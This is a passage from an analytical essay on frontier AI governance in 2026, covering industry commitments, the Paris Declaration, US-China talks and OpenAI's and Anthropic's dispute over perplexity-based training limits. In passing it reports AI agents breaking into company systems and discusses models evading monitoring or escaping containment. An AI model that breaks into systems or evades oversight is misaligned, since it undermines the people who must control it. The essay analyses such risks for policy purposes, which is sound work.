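Two months later, the White House responded with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after meeting President Trump in late September. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was a start and not all they would ever do.

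The commitment had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee

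These actions are clear and have deadlines, and rivals will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. If the six companies respond to deadlines as the Seoul signatories did, most will probably comply. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline while developing models as fast as it can. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

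Rivals abroad may also have taken the wrong message from the commitment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one", and Amodei said they had to work together to "win safely". A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude from this that the American companies had agreed to be careful with one another and to race everybody else.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. It lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, and gives the institute network a role in making test results easier to compare. In the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories agree to create a common framework for testing and managing the risks of frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut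 down their models, "including during training and internal use", which covers unreleased models like the prototype in the July incident. These mechanisms would let a company pause, but the declaration does not identify anything that would oblige it to.

Press reports differ on who signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Dutch list includes both Hugging Face and the company whose agents had broken into its systems. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google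 or Meta.

The two absent governments, the United States and China, were talking to each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese side said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. An incident channel could help each government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show whether the other country's companies were exercising restraint.

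| Step | Who took part | Action named | Means of checking | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | More than 1,200 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Build tools for pacing, with US government support | None yet; part of what the tools are for | SpaceX (xAI) as a company |
| Joint Commitment, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, audits, board reviews | Auditors chosen by each company | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers |
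| Paris Declaration, November | Nine states, nine companies | Common tests, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| US-China talks, September and November | Two governments | Dialogue, incident channel, human control | No details published | Companies, all other states |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Joint Commitment and the Paris Declaration, so they have more reason than most to expect similar conduct from each other and are the most likely pair to move first. Google and Meta signed only the American text, and Microsoft signed only the French one. To predict its rivals, a developer has to know which document each of them takes seriously. None of the documents sets a level of danger at which developers must stop. Stanciuc objects that the Paris text contains "no shared risk limits" and reports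 that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

### A number for everyone to watch

In November, OpenAI proposed a way to fill this gap. Pachocki published a record of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. He suggested that developers use such figures, with other measurements, to set "common limits" that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The standard would be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

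The measure is called perplexity. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece, or token, of a text. If it gives the N tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity the pretraining loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities once this loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

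On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before each increase. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, says the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the post, which could justify almost any pace. Pachocki's version is harder to dismiss, because a figure of 0.70 would at least let a developer say whether it was above or below it.

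Perplexity is attractive as a focal point because it is a single number that developers already calculate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company also knows the figure at the end of pretraining, before it has turned the model into an agent that might escape containment. Two METR staff members quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, were broadly favourable. One called it a natural basis for limits, and the other thought it much better than measuring computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

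Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Developers can change the figure by altering the training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to advance. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures behind the first of these:

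| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The limit would consistently err in favour of whichever company relied most on reinforcement learning.

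### Clear, measurable and hard to game

For a limit to work as a focal point, every developer has to know what counts as crossing it. Perplexity makes this difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. The models are equally good at predicting the word, but the second looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim raises this problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. For now, Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable.

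The limit also has to measure what people are worried about. Kaplan says he wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but a loss figure doesn't measure whether humans or AI are doing the research. In September Anthropic had proposed three other measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). These are more closely related to the danger but harder to define, because reasonable people can disagree about how much of a joint project the AI did. Mowshowitz complained at the end of November that Anthropic had still not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. In his reply, Kaplan suggests combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much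 AI speeds up AI research.

Combining measures makes a limit harder to game, but it can also stop harmless models and make agreement harder. Suppose developers must stop when any one of three measures crosses its threshold, and a company has an independent 10% chance of being able to fake each measure. It could fake all three only one time in a thousand. But if each measure also has an independent 10% chance of crossing its threshold for a harmless model, the rule would stop 27% of harmless models. Developers who expected this would press for looser thresholds. They would also have to negotiate three thresholds instead of one, and could disagree about who benefits from each.

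A rival must also be able to check the result, but the evidence it needs may help it race. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That is a fair reason, but competitors then have to take METR's word. An evaluator that competitors trust could check the confidential figures and tell them only whether a company was below an agreed limit, a job the institute network has never had. METR's experience suggests that this would work better for a simple number than for a judgement, since much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

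Whether this dispute is a battle of the sexes depends on whom each limit would favour. OpenAI's record shows a large improvement in pretraining since GPT-5.2, so a loss limit might stop the company fairly soon. That makes its proposal more credible than one that would bind only its rivals. But the published figures don't show whether Anthropic or Google would reach the limit first. This uncertainty could be useful because companies have less reason to fight over a limit when they don't know which of them it will hurt, though they will know more each month.

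Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and within two weeks Kaplan answered "in kind". In the terms of the six firms, one company disclosed without waiting for the others and another followed. Mowshowitz has called on Google to do the same. A company gives up much less by disclosing than by delaying, so the exchange is weak evidence that either company would stop at 0.70 if the other did, but it gives them the start of a common scale for making that promise.

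Neither company's measure seems good enough by itself. A loss limit combined with a capability test after reinforcement learning would catch both GPT-4.5 and o3 and still be simple enough for rivals to remember. OpenAI's proposal allows this, because Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" from the start.

### Whether only a crisis opens the way

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that any of this can succeed in normal times. They argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its own companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential models and training methods. Better summits won't change that, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging and weakens those who would block an agreement.

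Their precedents are the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international norms on nuclear safety; the 2007–08 financial crisis, which produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks; and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattacks, which strengthened national cyber agencies. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and do not claim that crises reliably produce good rules. Of the three precedents, only the financial crisis led to numerical limits on competing firms, in the form of capital requirements, and Basel III built on earlier rules.

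The study came out in March 2026, so the July break-ins are a small test of it. In the four months after the break-ins, six rival companies promised audits, nine governments signed a declaration, and Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue. The New Delhi summit in February had produced nothing comparable on dangerous models. This supports the view that shocks matter. But agents breaking into two companies' systems is far less serious than Chernobyl, and some of these steps may have had other causes. In early June, before the break-ins, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

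None of the steps included a common limit, probably because there was no agreed line in July for OpenAI's agents to have crossed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments agree on "red lines" and draft treaties before a crisis, since a response works best when it can use existing institutions and tools. Perplexity entered the debate only in November.

The battle of the sexes shows why a bigger shock might not make up for this, since fear can make rivals want an agreement badly without helping them choose the same one. Suppose a disaster cuts the payoff for failing to agree from 2 to 0. Both companies now have much more to lose from holding out. Yet in the equilibrium where each sometimes insists on its favourite, the chance that they agree rises only from 48% to 49%, because each also has more reason to hope that the other will give in. The same reason, or a similar one, explains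 why the British students who played for larger prizes did no better.

A crisis could also make things worse. If Americans blamed a Chinese model for it, or the Chinese blamed an American one, each government might conclude that it had to get further ahead. Some of the dangers that developers describe would also leave no chance to recover, so waiting for a disaster large enough to force an agreement is a poor plan. Wilkinson and colleagues instead advise preparing in advance. Much of that work could start now, including shutdown procedures, private channels between governments, and safety institutes with formal powers to act in an emergency. The Paris Declaration and the US-China incident channel provide a small part of this. The limit itself has not been set, but OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a provisional one without waiting for a disaster or for either government.
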